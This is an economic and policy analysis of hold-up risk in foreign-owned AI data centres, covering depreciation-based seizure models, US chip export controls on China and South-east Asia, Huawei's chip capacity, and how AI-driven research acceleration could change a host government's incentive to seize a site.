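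Companies were staging investments before economists modelled the practice. Thomas and Worrall cite Theodore Moran's finding that chemical and petrochemical companies departed from the best engineering plan to have something new to offer when a host government pressed them. Companies did this even in Canada, a rich democracy with reliable courts. Thomas and Worrall describe Imperial Oil's project in the Cold Lake tar sands, which the company cancelled in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme, and later resumed in six stages. An executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there".

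Yeon-Koo Che and József Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, studied parties that keep investing while they bargain over how to divide the result. In the usual account, an investor spends too little because its partner will take part of the gain from every extra dollar. But a partner that expects the investor to make up any shortfall in the next round has no reason to accept less today just because the project is still small, since it can wait until the project is bigger. The investor would then bear nearly the whole loss from underinvesting, so it invests fully.

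This argument requires patient parties, an investor that can invest more later, and a final share that covers what the investor has spent. It also assumes that the parties must agree on a division before any of them can benefit. A host that can keep the servers does not need the investor's agreement, so the argument applies more to disputes over rents and prices than to seizure.

### A simple rule for comparing mines and chips

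These models make different assumptions about time, technology and bargaining, so their numbers are hard to compare. A simpler calculation, original to this report, illustrates the effect of depreciation.

Suppose a contributor has installed assets that cost K. They earn r a year for every dollar invested, before the cost of replacing them. The holder discounts future income at a rate of ρ a year. If it seizes the assets, it keeps a fraction φ of their productivity, and their earnings then fall at a rate of δ a year because nobody replaces them. An income that shrinks at rate δ is worth its first year's amount divided by ρ + δ, so

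value of seizing = φrK / (ρ + δ)

If the holder cooperates, the contributor replaces whatever wears out and earnings stay at rK. The holder receives a share s of them indefinitely:

value of cooperating = srK / ρ

The holder therefore refrains from seizing if

s ≥ φρ / (ρ + δ)

At a discount rate of 10 percent, a steady dollar a year is worth $10, one that shrinks by 3 percent annually is worth $7.69, and one that shrinks by 35 percent is worth $2.22. If the holder can run seized assets as well as the contributor could (φ = 1), it needs 77 percent of the earnings of a mine that loses 3 percent a year, but only 22 percent of the earnings of chips that lose 35 percent. The 35 percent rate for chips is an assumption, and estimates of the real rate vary.

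The contributor has to make a living from the rest. Each dollar of assets costs it ρ a year in interest and δ in replacements, so it invests only if

(1 − s)r ≥ ρ + δ

The table puts the two conditions together, with the same 10 percent discount rate for both sides.

| | Mine (δ = 3%) | Medium-lived assets (δ = 10%) | Fast-ageing chips (δ = 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest share that satisfies the holder | 77% | 50% | 22% |
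| Contributor's yearly cost per $100 of assets | $13 | $20 | $45 |
| Yearly earnings needed to satisfy both | $56 | $40 | $58 |
| Earnings needed, as a multiple of cost | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The last row matters most. It shows how many times its cost a project must earn before any division of the earnings will keep both parties in the agreement. If property were perfectly secure and the holder took nothing, a multiple of 1 would be enough in every column. A mine has to earn 4.3 times its cost, so even the successful mine in the earlier example, which earned 400 on an outlay of 100, would fall just short. Chips have to earn only 1.3 times their cost. Many more projects can earn that much, although a business with thin margins would still fall short.

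For the $30 billion of computing hardware that Epoch AI expects in a one-gigawatt site, the rule requires earnings of about $17.4 billion a year. The holder would get $3.9 billion of that, and the contributor would get $13.5 billion, just enough to pay for interest and replacements. The seized hardware would be worth about $39 billion to the holder, the value of receiving $3.9 billion a year forever. The calculation leaves out the costs of electricity and the building.

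A data centre also contains long-lived site assets, such as the halls and the power connection. Which column they belong in depends on whether they can earn money without up-to-date chips. If they cannot, the earnings of the whole site fall as fast as the chips' do, and the holder gains little by seizing a building that will soon be full of obsolete machines. If the holder can sell the electricity to a factory or rent the halls to another tenant, those assets keep their value and belong in the left-hand column. In that case, contributors would do well to let the host own them from the start, as in Abu Dhabi.

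Know-how enters the rule through φ. If the holder gets only half as much out of seized assets as the contributor would, it needs 38 percent of the mine's earnings or 11 percent of the chips'. Growth has a similar effect, because the holder gives up more by seizing the assets of a project that would have grown. If the project would expand by 5 percent a year under cooperation and φ is 1, the required shares are again 38 and 11 percent. This may be part of why promises of expansion are so prominent in agreements like those in the Gulf.

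### When the rule stops protecting the contributor

The required share for chips is low only if the holder is patient. At a discount rate of 100 percent, it rises from 22 to 74 percent, almost what a patient holder would demand from a mine. A contributor that still discounts at 10 percent would then need earnings of 3.9 times its cost. A ruler who expects to lose power soon might give the future this little weight, as might a government at war or one that believes the models already on the site are all it will ever need. Christensen (2010), in *Democracy and Expropriations*, argues that competitive elections can also shorten a leader's horizon, since the next president will bear much of the loss from reduced investment, and finds some support for this in data on seizures in 27 developing countries.

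The holder also has to believe that the investment will continue. If everyone knows that the contributor will leave in five years and take its equipment, then at a 10 percent discount rate and with φ at 1, the holder needs 56 percent of the chips' earnings to refrain from seizing them, compared with 22 percent if it expects the investment to continue. With less than two and a half years left, it would rather seize the chips than receive all their earnings until the contributor leaves. The contributor would expect this and stop replacing chips earlier, which would make the holder prefer seizure sooner. An agreement that both sides expect to renew is therefore safer than one they expect to end, even if the contract has an expiry date.

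The rule does not restrain a holder at all if it can buy replacements from someone else. If it seizes the assets, runs them as well as the contributor did, and buys new chips at the ordinary price as old ones wear out, it spends δK a year and keeps (r − δ)K a year forever. It would need a share of at least 1 − δ/r to refrain from seizing, but the contributor can offer at most 1 − (ρ + δ)/r, which is always less. When each $100 of chips earns $58 a year, the holder would want 40 percent and the contributor could offer at most 22 percent. No division of the earnings prevents seizure, however fast the chips age, because the contributor must earn a return on the original equipment, which the holder gets for nothing by seizing it.

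The agreement can survive even when replacements are available, as long as they cost the holder enough more than they cost the contributor. For the chips in the table, a price difference of about 29 percent makes an agreement possible again, provided the chips earn the required $58. For the mine, replacement parts would have to cost more than four times the normal price. Poor quality counts as a higher price, since a substitute chip that sells for the same amount but does a third less work effectively costs 50 percent more.

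Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, make a similar point in general terms. A country that seizes a company's property keeps the training its workers have already received, but it loses the parts and managers that the company must keep sending. Seizure is much less attractive if nobody else will supply them. Tomz and Wright are wary of assuming that the country will be shut out permanently, because other investors did not suffer the loss and might be glad to take the first company's place. A country that defaults on a loan can find another bank, since one bank's money is as good as another's. Skills and components that only a few companies can provide are harder to replace, so direct investors may have a more effective threat than lenders.

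Fast depreciation and scarce replacements together protect the contributor. Commodity servers that lose 35 percent of their value a year would give the contributor little protection, because any distributor could restock the site. A Gulf government today has fewer independent sources of advanced AI chips than the number of brands suggests. Humain's AMD chips reduce its dependence on Nvidia, but AMD is also an American company, and the US government could stop deliveries from both with the same order.

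## The view that the chip supplier gains the upper hand

A host that needs new American chips every few years has a reason not to interfere with those already installed, but that need also lets the supplier make demands. On this view, hold-up is still possible when chips depreciate fast, but the supplier is now the one who can practise it. The host has paid for halls and power plants that last for decades, and they earn little unless someone keeps selling it chips.

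### When the host has the sunk costs

A host with an empty data hall is in much the same position as Klein and colleagues' newspaper without a press. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site's buildings, cooling and electrical equipment at $14 billion, or about $1.8 billion a year to finance and write off, and the cost of its servers at $30 billion, or about $7.2 billion a year. Suppose the site earns just enough, after running costs, to cover both. Before it builds, the host would refuse to pay any more for servers. Once the $14 billion is spent, the host does better to buy servers at a price that leaves it almost nothing than to keep the halls empty. The supplier could therefore raise its price by almost 25 percent, taking nearly all of the $1.8 billion a year, and still make the sale.

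If the host and the supplier can't agree on terms for new servers, the host can sell its electricity to a smelter or a city, but probably few others could use a hall designed for AI servers. The supplier faces no comparable loss, because it has already been paid for the first set of servers and can sell the next set to someone else while chips are scarce. It can also press for better terms more than once, because a hall that lasts 15 years will need two more sets.

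A chip company has reason not to exploit a customer's dependence in this way, because other customers would notice and might build less. Its government has less to lose from making demands, and the best-documented demands have been political. *Silicon Statecraft*, discussed below, describes, for example, American licence conditions that restrict who may enter a Microsoft-run site in the UAE.

Refusing to supply new chips hurts the host gradually, as its old ones age. Withholding software updates and spare parts also takes time to have an effect, because a server can keep running the software already installed on it. But where an American company manages a site's cloud service, it can revoke the host's administrator access immediately.

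In *The Landlord Question*, Marks thinks the host keeps more power than this. He describes Saudi Arabia as an AI landlord that owns the building, provides the power and writes the lease, while the tenant brings chips, models and customers. Tenants cannot easily leave because their data, weights and customer connections are on the landlord's property. But Marks adds that Chinese companies would be the most natural customers for spare Gulf capacity, and that Washington may require Humain to turn them away in exchange for more American chips. The host can therefore have power over its current tenants and still need Washington's permission to fill new data halls. The stakes could be large, since Marks cites a projection that AI data centres will use up to 11.6 percent of Saudi electricity by 2030.

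### Stranded halls in Malaysia

Malaysia may soon have many stranded assets, which still work but can no longer earn back their cost. It approved about $92 billion of data-centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts.

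Much of this capacity serves Chinese companies, which could rent chips in Malaysia that they could not import. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that more than 45 percent of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has Chinese owners or tenants. With Singapore and Indonesia included, the estimate is 32 percent, or as much as 63 percent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

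On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to these four countries and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It also restricted sales of computing power to Chinese companies by data centres anywhere in the world. Malaysia gave way quickly, telling operators to comply the day before the rule took effect, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 24, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related firms. The same day, Malaysia advised operators not to host or serve any of the seven, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Hosting the data centres gave Malaysia little bargaining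 power, because the operators need more American chips to fill the halls they are still building.

The owners of those halls and their lenders will bear much of the loss. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients, and would owe a penalty if they didn't use it. The manager also thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never materialise. Garcia Herrero finds that South-east Asian banks supplied 31 percent of the region's syndicated data-centre loans, and Chinese banks 12 percent. A measure aimed at China could therefore considerably damage banks in Singapore and Malaysia.

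Whether the halls end up stranded depends on whether other customers want them. Asian data centres are already approaching American clients, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by only 7 percent between the end of October and late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The market seems to be losing some customers rather than collapsing. But American clients may not come, because President Trump announced a plan in November to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad. Kenanga, a research house quoted by Xinhua, estimates that this could affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's pipeline, though the US government has yet to settle the details.

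### The American case for using the leverage

Some American analysts regard this dependence as the main benefit of exporting chips. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) compares American-backed data centres in the Gulf to military bases, and argues that the data centres give Washington "real veto power when security lines are crossed". Its main example is Microsoft's investment in G42. White House officials praised the investment for pushing G42 to cut ties with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The article recommends contracts that automatically reduce a partner's computing quota if a banned company gains access, and restore it once the partner fixes the problem. This resembles Schelling's advice to punish small offences with small penalties.

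A supplier that uses its leverage often, however, gives its customers a reason to pay for an alternative. According to the same War on the Rocks article, the Biden administration's plans for closer oversight of foreign cloud customers made American providers slower and less predictable to deal with. Huawei had a cloud centre in Riyadh, which Gulf buyers could use to negotiate better terms. The article reports no documented wave of customers switching to Huawei, but some came to treat Chinese platforms as their practical first choice when they could not wait.

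Analysts who favour restricting China argue instead that the supplier should use its power to slow a rival down, even if it gets no concession in return. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### The case for sovereignty

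Critics in the Gulf and Europe describe the same dependence from the buyers' side. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) asks whether the Gulf's alliance with Washington and Silicon Valley will bring economic dynamism or "acute vulnerability". In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer calls computing power the UAE's most ambitious bet ever and the one most likely to fail.

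The Gulf states have also put money into American AI companies. Phenomenal World reports that Abu Dhabi's fund MGX backed OpenAI, that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic, and that MGX and G42 have promised $1.4 trillion of American investment over ten years. The promised money is more useful to the Gulf states because they can still withhold it. What they have already invested is now under American jurisdiction and so gives them little protection.

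European advocates of technological sovereignty want to rely less on American suppliers for similar reasons. Garcia Herrero notes that the November rule may cover data centres in Finland used by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. If so, an American agency could influence which customers a site inside the European Union may serve. Marks suggests in another essay that European countries could use Gulf partnerships to diversify their sources of computing power. They would have more data centre hosts to choose from, but the chips would still be American and subject to the same licences. Europe has some leverage that the Gulf lacks, because the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, but withholding those machines to put pressure on the United States would also cut off Europe's own supply of chips.

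### Export controls on China

Chinese AI developers offer the best test of what happens when a chip supply is cut off. The United States began restricting their access to advanced chips in October 2022 and has tightened the controls several times since, though not steadily. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export advanced chips.

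The early controls applied mainly to shipments. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could rent one in Johor and use it over the internet. BIS (2026) described the November 19 rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through such arrangements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined score of more than 12 million on the government's measure of chip performance. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one site, so an operator cannot avoid the rule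 by splitting a large customer's computing among them.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. An operator that bought them for another purpose needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Washington is using operators' need for future chips to control how they use the chips they already own. This is the clearest case of the reversed hold-up, because the operator must now accept different terms from those it bought the chips under.

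### What Chinese developers expect to lose

The clearest estimate of the damage comes from Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot is unusually exposed. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it rents the computing power it trains its models on and gives priority to overseas providers. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

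A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. If each new model still matched its rivals on launch day, the longer gap would set Moonshot back by about three months on average, and by six at worst. The setback would be greater if the shortage also made each model weaker. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

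The effect on Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, is harder to isolate. It planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date, but the rule took effect only on the 19th. One of Reuters' sources blamed part of the delay on American companies' measures against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The new restrictions could push the launch back further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models up to four times its size. Better design can make up for some of a developer's chip shortage.

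Anonymous insiders made these forecasts within days of the rule, and the complete loss of access they describe has not happened. Washington may grant some licences, and some operators may break the rule. The forecasts are still useful because Moonshot knows better than outsiders how much of its training depends on foreign sites.

### Old, rented and smuggled chips

A cut-off does not remove the chips a country already has, and in China those chips have become more valuable. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* reports that H100 rents rose by 20 to 30 percent between October 2025 and spring 2026. One H200 system, bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use. TrendForce's sources attribute the increases to soaring demand and more expensive components, especially memory, so export controls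 are at most part of the explanation.

A supply cut-off can slow the depreciation of chips already in the country, which is a problem for any argument that relies on fast depreciation. A chip loses value mostly because better chips come on the market, and a cut-off keeps many of those out of the country. The older chips may therefore keep much of their value for an owner that sells only to local customers or uses them for its own government. They still lose value for a developer that competes abroad, because its rivals can buy the new chips.

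Renting has been the most important way round the controls. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that capacity rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could have reached 32 percent in 2027. About two-thirds of this capacity is in South-east Asia. Losing all the rented capacity would be a serious but temporary setback for a country that could buy freely. Worldwide sales of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and a stock growing at that rate would recover from a 23 percent loss in three to four months. China will need longer, because the controls also limit what it can buy or make.

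An operator can rent out some chips and smuggle others to China, and the two activities look much alike from outside. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) notes that Speedmatrix, one of the firms blacklisted with Megaspeed, reportedly ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. The November rule makes large rentals harder to hide behind a foreign company, because it is based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

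### Huawei as an alternative supplier

China also makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's as follows.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 chips, measured in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Likely price of a leading chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |
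| Peak arithmetic speed of that chip (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, partly because export controls keep their manufacturer from buying advanced lithography machines.

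Price matters as well as quantity. By the previous section's calculation, the threat of a cut-off could restrain a holder only if replacements cost it at least about 29 percent more than they cost the contributor. Nvidia's chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's, so the difference is well above that threshold for training large models. But the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic when a finished model is generating text. A holder with access to Huawei's chips might find them good enough for that work, though it would also have to put up with worse software, which Epoch AI describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

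Huawei also depends on foreign parts. Its main chip in 2025, the 910C, used processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Huawei stockpiled these parts in 2024 and 2025 by buying and smuggling them. About a third of the chips it will make in 2026 rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch AI projects that the stockpile will run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11 percent.

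*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings can use by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images, and inferred the likely mix of chips from Huawei's sales. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

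Chinese companies have made larger claims. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. The part in use may be small. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, whose operating buildings draw about 170 megawatts. Z.ai also still expects the American rule to delay its next model, which would be odd if it had a gigawatt of adequate chips at home. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan's claim is true, domestic chips can train large models, though training costs more and fewer chips are available.

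China has plenty of data centres but relatively little recent AI hardware. Its data-centre capacity is more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). But only about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States.

Huawei can offer other hosts even less. The UAE's May 2025 agreement allowed for about 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Even if all of them were H100s, replacing them would take 57 percent of Huawei's AI chip output in 2026, and Chinese developers are themselves short of chips.

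### How long a cut-off takes to hurt

The delay depends a good deal on whether a developer rents its chips or owns them. A developer that rents can lose access as soon as the company it rents from must choose between keeping it as a customer and receiving the next chip delivery, which under the November rule means about three months. Its next major model then comes late, so the damage becomes visible within about a year. A developer that owns its chips keeps them but cannot add better ones. At the 35 percent depreciation rate assumed earlier, a stock of chips without replacements would earn 65 percent of its original income after one year, 42 percent after two and 27 percent after three. The Chinese rental prices suggest that the decline can be slower in a protected market.

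For China as a whole, the effect took much longer to appear. In August 2026, nearly four years after the first controls, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but level with China in AI models. The controls never cut China off completely, because Chinese companies could rent, stockpile and smuggle chips throughout. Closing those gaps in the controls took the United States four years and required pressure on several other countries.

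A government that seized a foreign data centre would probably start from a better position than the Chinese developers and then decline faster. It would gain a large stock of chips at once. Abu Dhabi's campus could eventually hold 2.5 million chips. Even if they were all H100s, that would be nearly three times Huawei's output for 2026. But a Gulf state has no chip industry to fall back on, and it would lose the foreign companies that rent most of the site. Chinese developers kept their home market, where ByteDance's Doubao chatbot alone has 345 million monthly users. They also had years of warning as the controls tightened, whereas a government preparing for a seizure would have to stockpile spare parts without alarming its supplier.

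A supplier can adjust or undo a cut-off more easily than a host can undo a seizure. Washington has tightened its controls on China in steps, and it could relax them in exchange for concessions. Garcia Herrero points out that the two countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and that China can threaten to restrict rare earths in return. A host that sends police into a data centre can hand the building back, but the owner will hesitate to send more chips there.

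A seizure brings most of its benefit on the first day, but losing access to new chips may hurt the holder most in the second and third years.

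## The view that one well-timed seizure is enough

The no-seizure rule restrains a holder only if later deliveries still matter to it. A holder that expects to have what it wants within a year has little reason to fear losses in the second and third years. If the AI on a site could give whoever controls it a lasting advantage over everyone else, the next shipment of chips would matter very little by comparison.

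### How little chips age in six months

Chips whose earning power falls continuously at 35 percent a year earn e^(−0.35t) of their original income after t years. After six months they still earn 84 percent. (If they lose 35 percent over a full year, as in the earlier estimate for a developer cut off from new chips, the figure is 81 percent.)

Even this exaggerates the loss for a holder that wants to train models on the chips rather than rent them out, because chips that still work do as many calculations per second as when they were new.

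A short horizon greatly changes the no-seizure rule. Suppose the holder expects not to need the contributor after some deadline, so it counts only the income it will receive before then. Also assume that it discounts the future at 10 percent a year and can run the assets as well as the contributor could. The table shows the share of earnings the holder would have to receive for it not to seize the assets.

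| Time until the holder stops needing the contributor | Earning power the chips still have by then | Share needed: chips | Share needed: mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 year | 70% | 85% | 99% |
| 2 years | 50% | 73% | 97% |
| 5 years | 17% | 51% | 93% |
| No deadline | – | 22% | 77% |

If the deadline is six months away, the contributor would have to give up 92 percent of the earnings. It could afford that only if the chips earned about 12 times their yearly cost, compared with 1.3 times when there is no deadline. With a deadline that close, fast depreciation protects the contributor hardly better than owning a mine would.

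These figures leave out any prize for a successful seizure. Suppose the $30 billion of servers in a one-gigawatt site cost $13.5 billion a year in interest and replacements, and earn twice that. If the contributor keeps only enough to cover its costs, the holder receives $13.5 billion a year, worth $135 billion today. Seizing the servers would bring the holder about $60 billion before any such prize, so a patient holder gains more from continued investment unless the expected prize exceeds $75 billion. A one in twenty chance of an advantage worth $1.5 trillion would match that amount, provided that the seized chips and models keep working, which shutdown switches or divided weights might prevent.

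### Why promises fail when power shifts quickly

Political scientists studying war know this difficulty. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) builds on a model James Fearon published in 1995. Two states divide a territory every year, and one is growing stronger. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year, and the rising state would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 percent chance in any later year. War permanently destroys a fifth of the territory's value.

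If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to get 0.56 by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves 0.44 for the declining state. A patient declining state would therefore rather fight, even if its rival offered it the whole territory for the first year. Yet both would do better with a permanent 60–40 split, which gives the declining state 0.60 instead of 0.56 and the rising state 0.40 instead of the 0.24 it could expect from fighting now. They can't agree on this split because the rising state would abandon it a year later.

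Powell shows that the same mechanism applies wherever the parties can't commit to future divisions, each can use force to lock in some share, force destroys part of what they are dividing, and the shares they could lock in change over time. Agreement breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the whole gain from avoiding a fight.

A shared data centre can meet all four conditions. Suppose it produces income of 1 a year, and next year's income is worth 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The holder could secure 4 by seizing the site today. The contributor could secure 2 by leaving today but 8 by leaving a year from now, when its models will have improved so much that it hardly needs the site. The most the contributor can credibly offer is this year's entire output plus what remains next year after it takes its 8, or 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. This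 is less than 4, so the holder does better to seize the site. If the contributor could secure only 3 by leaving next year, it could offer up to 7.3 and the two could easily agree.

In this example, the holder seizes because it is about to become weaker. The contributor promises more chips, but both sides know it will soon have no reason to send them. If the holder is about to become stronger instead, the contributor can't rely on its promise to keep sharing, and so has a reason to stop deliveries or remove its servers while it still can.

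Penalties and reputation may not solve this problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that sums that look large today might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. The arbitration penalties in Microsoft's agreement with G42 would have the same weakness. A government's intentions may also change once it has the power to act on them, so even an honest promise by today's leaders gives limited reassurance.

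Gradual shifts in power are much less dangerous. In a second model by Fearon, which Powell also examines, states bargain over land that itself adds to military strength. If each piece of land adds only a little, the weaker state concedes bit by bit and they never fight. A mountain pass can cause a war if controlling it suddenly changes the odds by enough. If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, control of the pass would have to raise the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Ordinary chip deliveries are like the small pieces of land, but an AI model that could do its own research might be like the pass.

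Economic power has rarely changed hands this fast. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", so the case for a single seizure depends on AI being an exception.

### Signs that AI is speeding up its own development

AI might be an exception because it can help build its successor. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

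The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

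The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave this report as its main reason for moving its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather use it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

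Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, which is how they interpreted METR's result. Before METR's report, even the fastest version of that model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. As recently as August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported almost no change in their forecasts. A model that was this wrong about the present could also be wrong about 2027, in either direction. But as the $1.5 trillion example shows, a holder might seize a site without being at all confident in the forecasts.

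The holder would still have to time the seizure correctly. Foreign engineers would probably leave afterwards, so a holder that acted before AI could replace them would have chips and models but too few people to improve them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all need doing, of which AI can take over only some. Extra AI labour on the automated tasks is then a poor substitute for missing people on the rest. A holder that waited until AI could do every task would face a contributor with the same kind of AI and probably more chips to run it on.

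### Whether software can accelerate without new chips

After a cut-off, the holder would have a fixed stock of chips. Economists studying whether AI could set off a rapid acceleration through better software alone also assume a fixed stock, so their debate applies directly to a seizure.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat better algorithms as the result of two inputs: thinking, by people or AI, and computing power for experiments. If more thinking can replace experiments, software progress can keep accelerating on the same chips, as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. But if every good idea needs a large experiment, additional AI researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances. They find this fairly implausible, since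 a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

They estimated how well thinking and computing power replace each other at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. A value above 1 means thinking can largely stand in for computing power, and a value near 0 means each is useless without the other. Using raw computing power, they got 2.58. When they instead counted experiments at close to the size of the newest models, which become more expensive as models grow, they got a value indistinguishable from 0.

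The data are too limited to choose between these answers. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to know exactly how the inputs combine. They multiply three numbers:

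- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
- the growth in research effort that comes from more capable models
- the growth in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms, which they put at about 6.5

If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up without any growth in chips or staff. For that to happen, the middle number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

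Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, but they expect the value to keep rising, so progress might still become self-sustaining soon.

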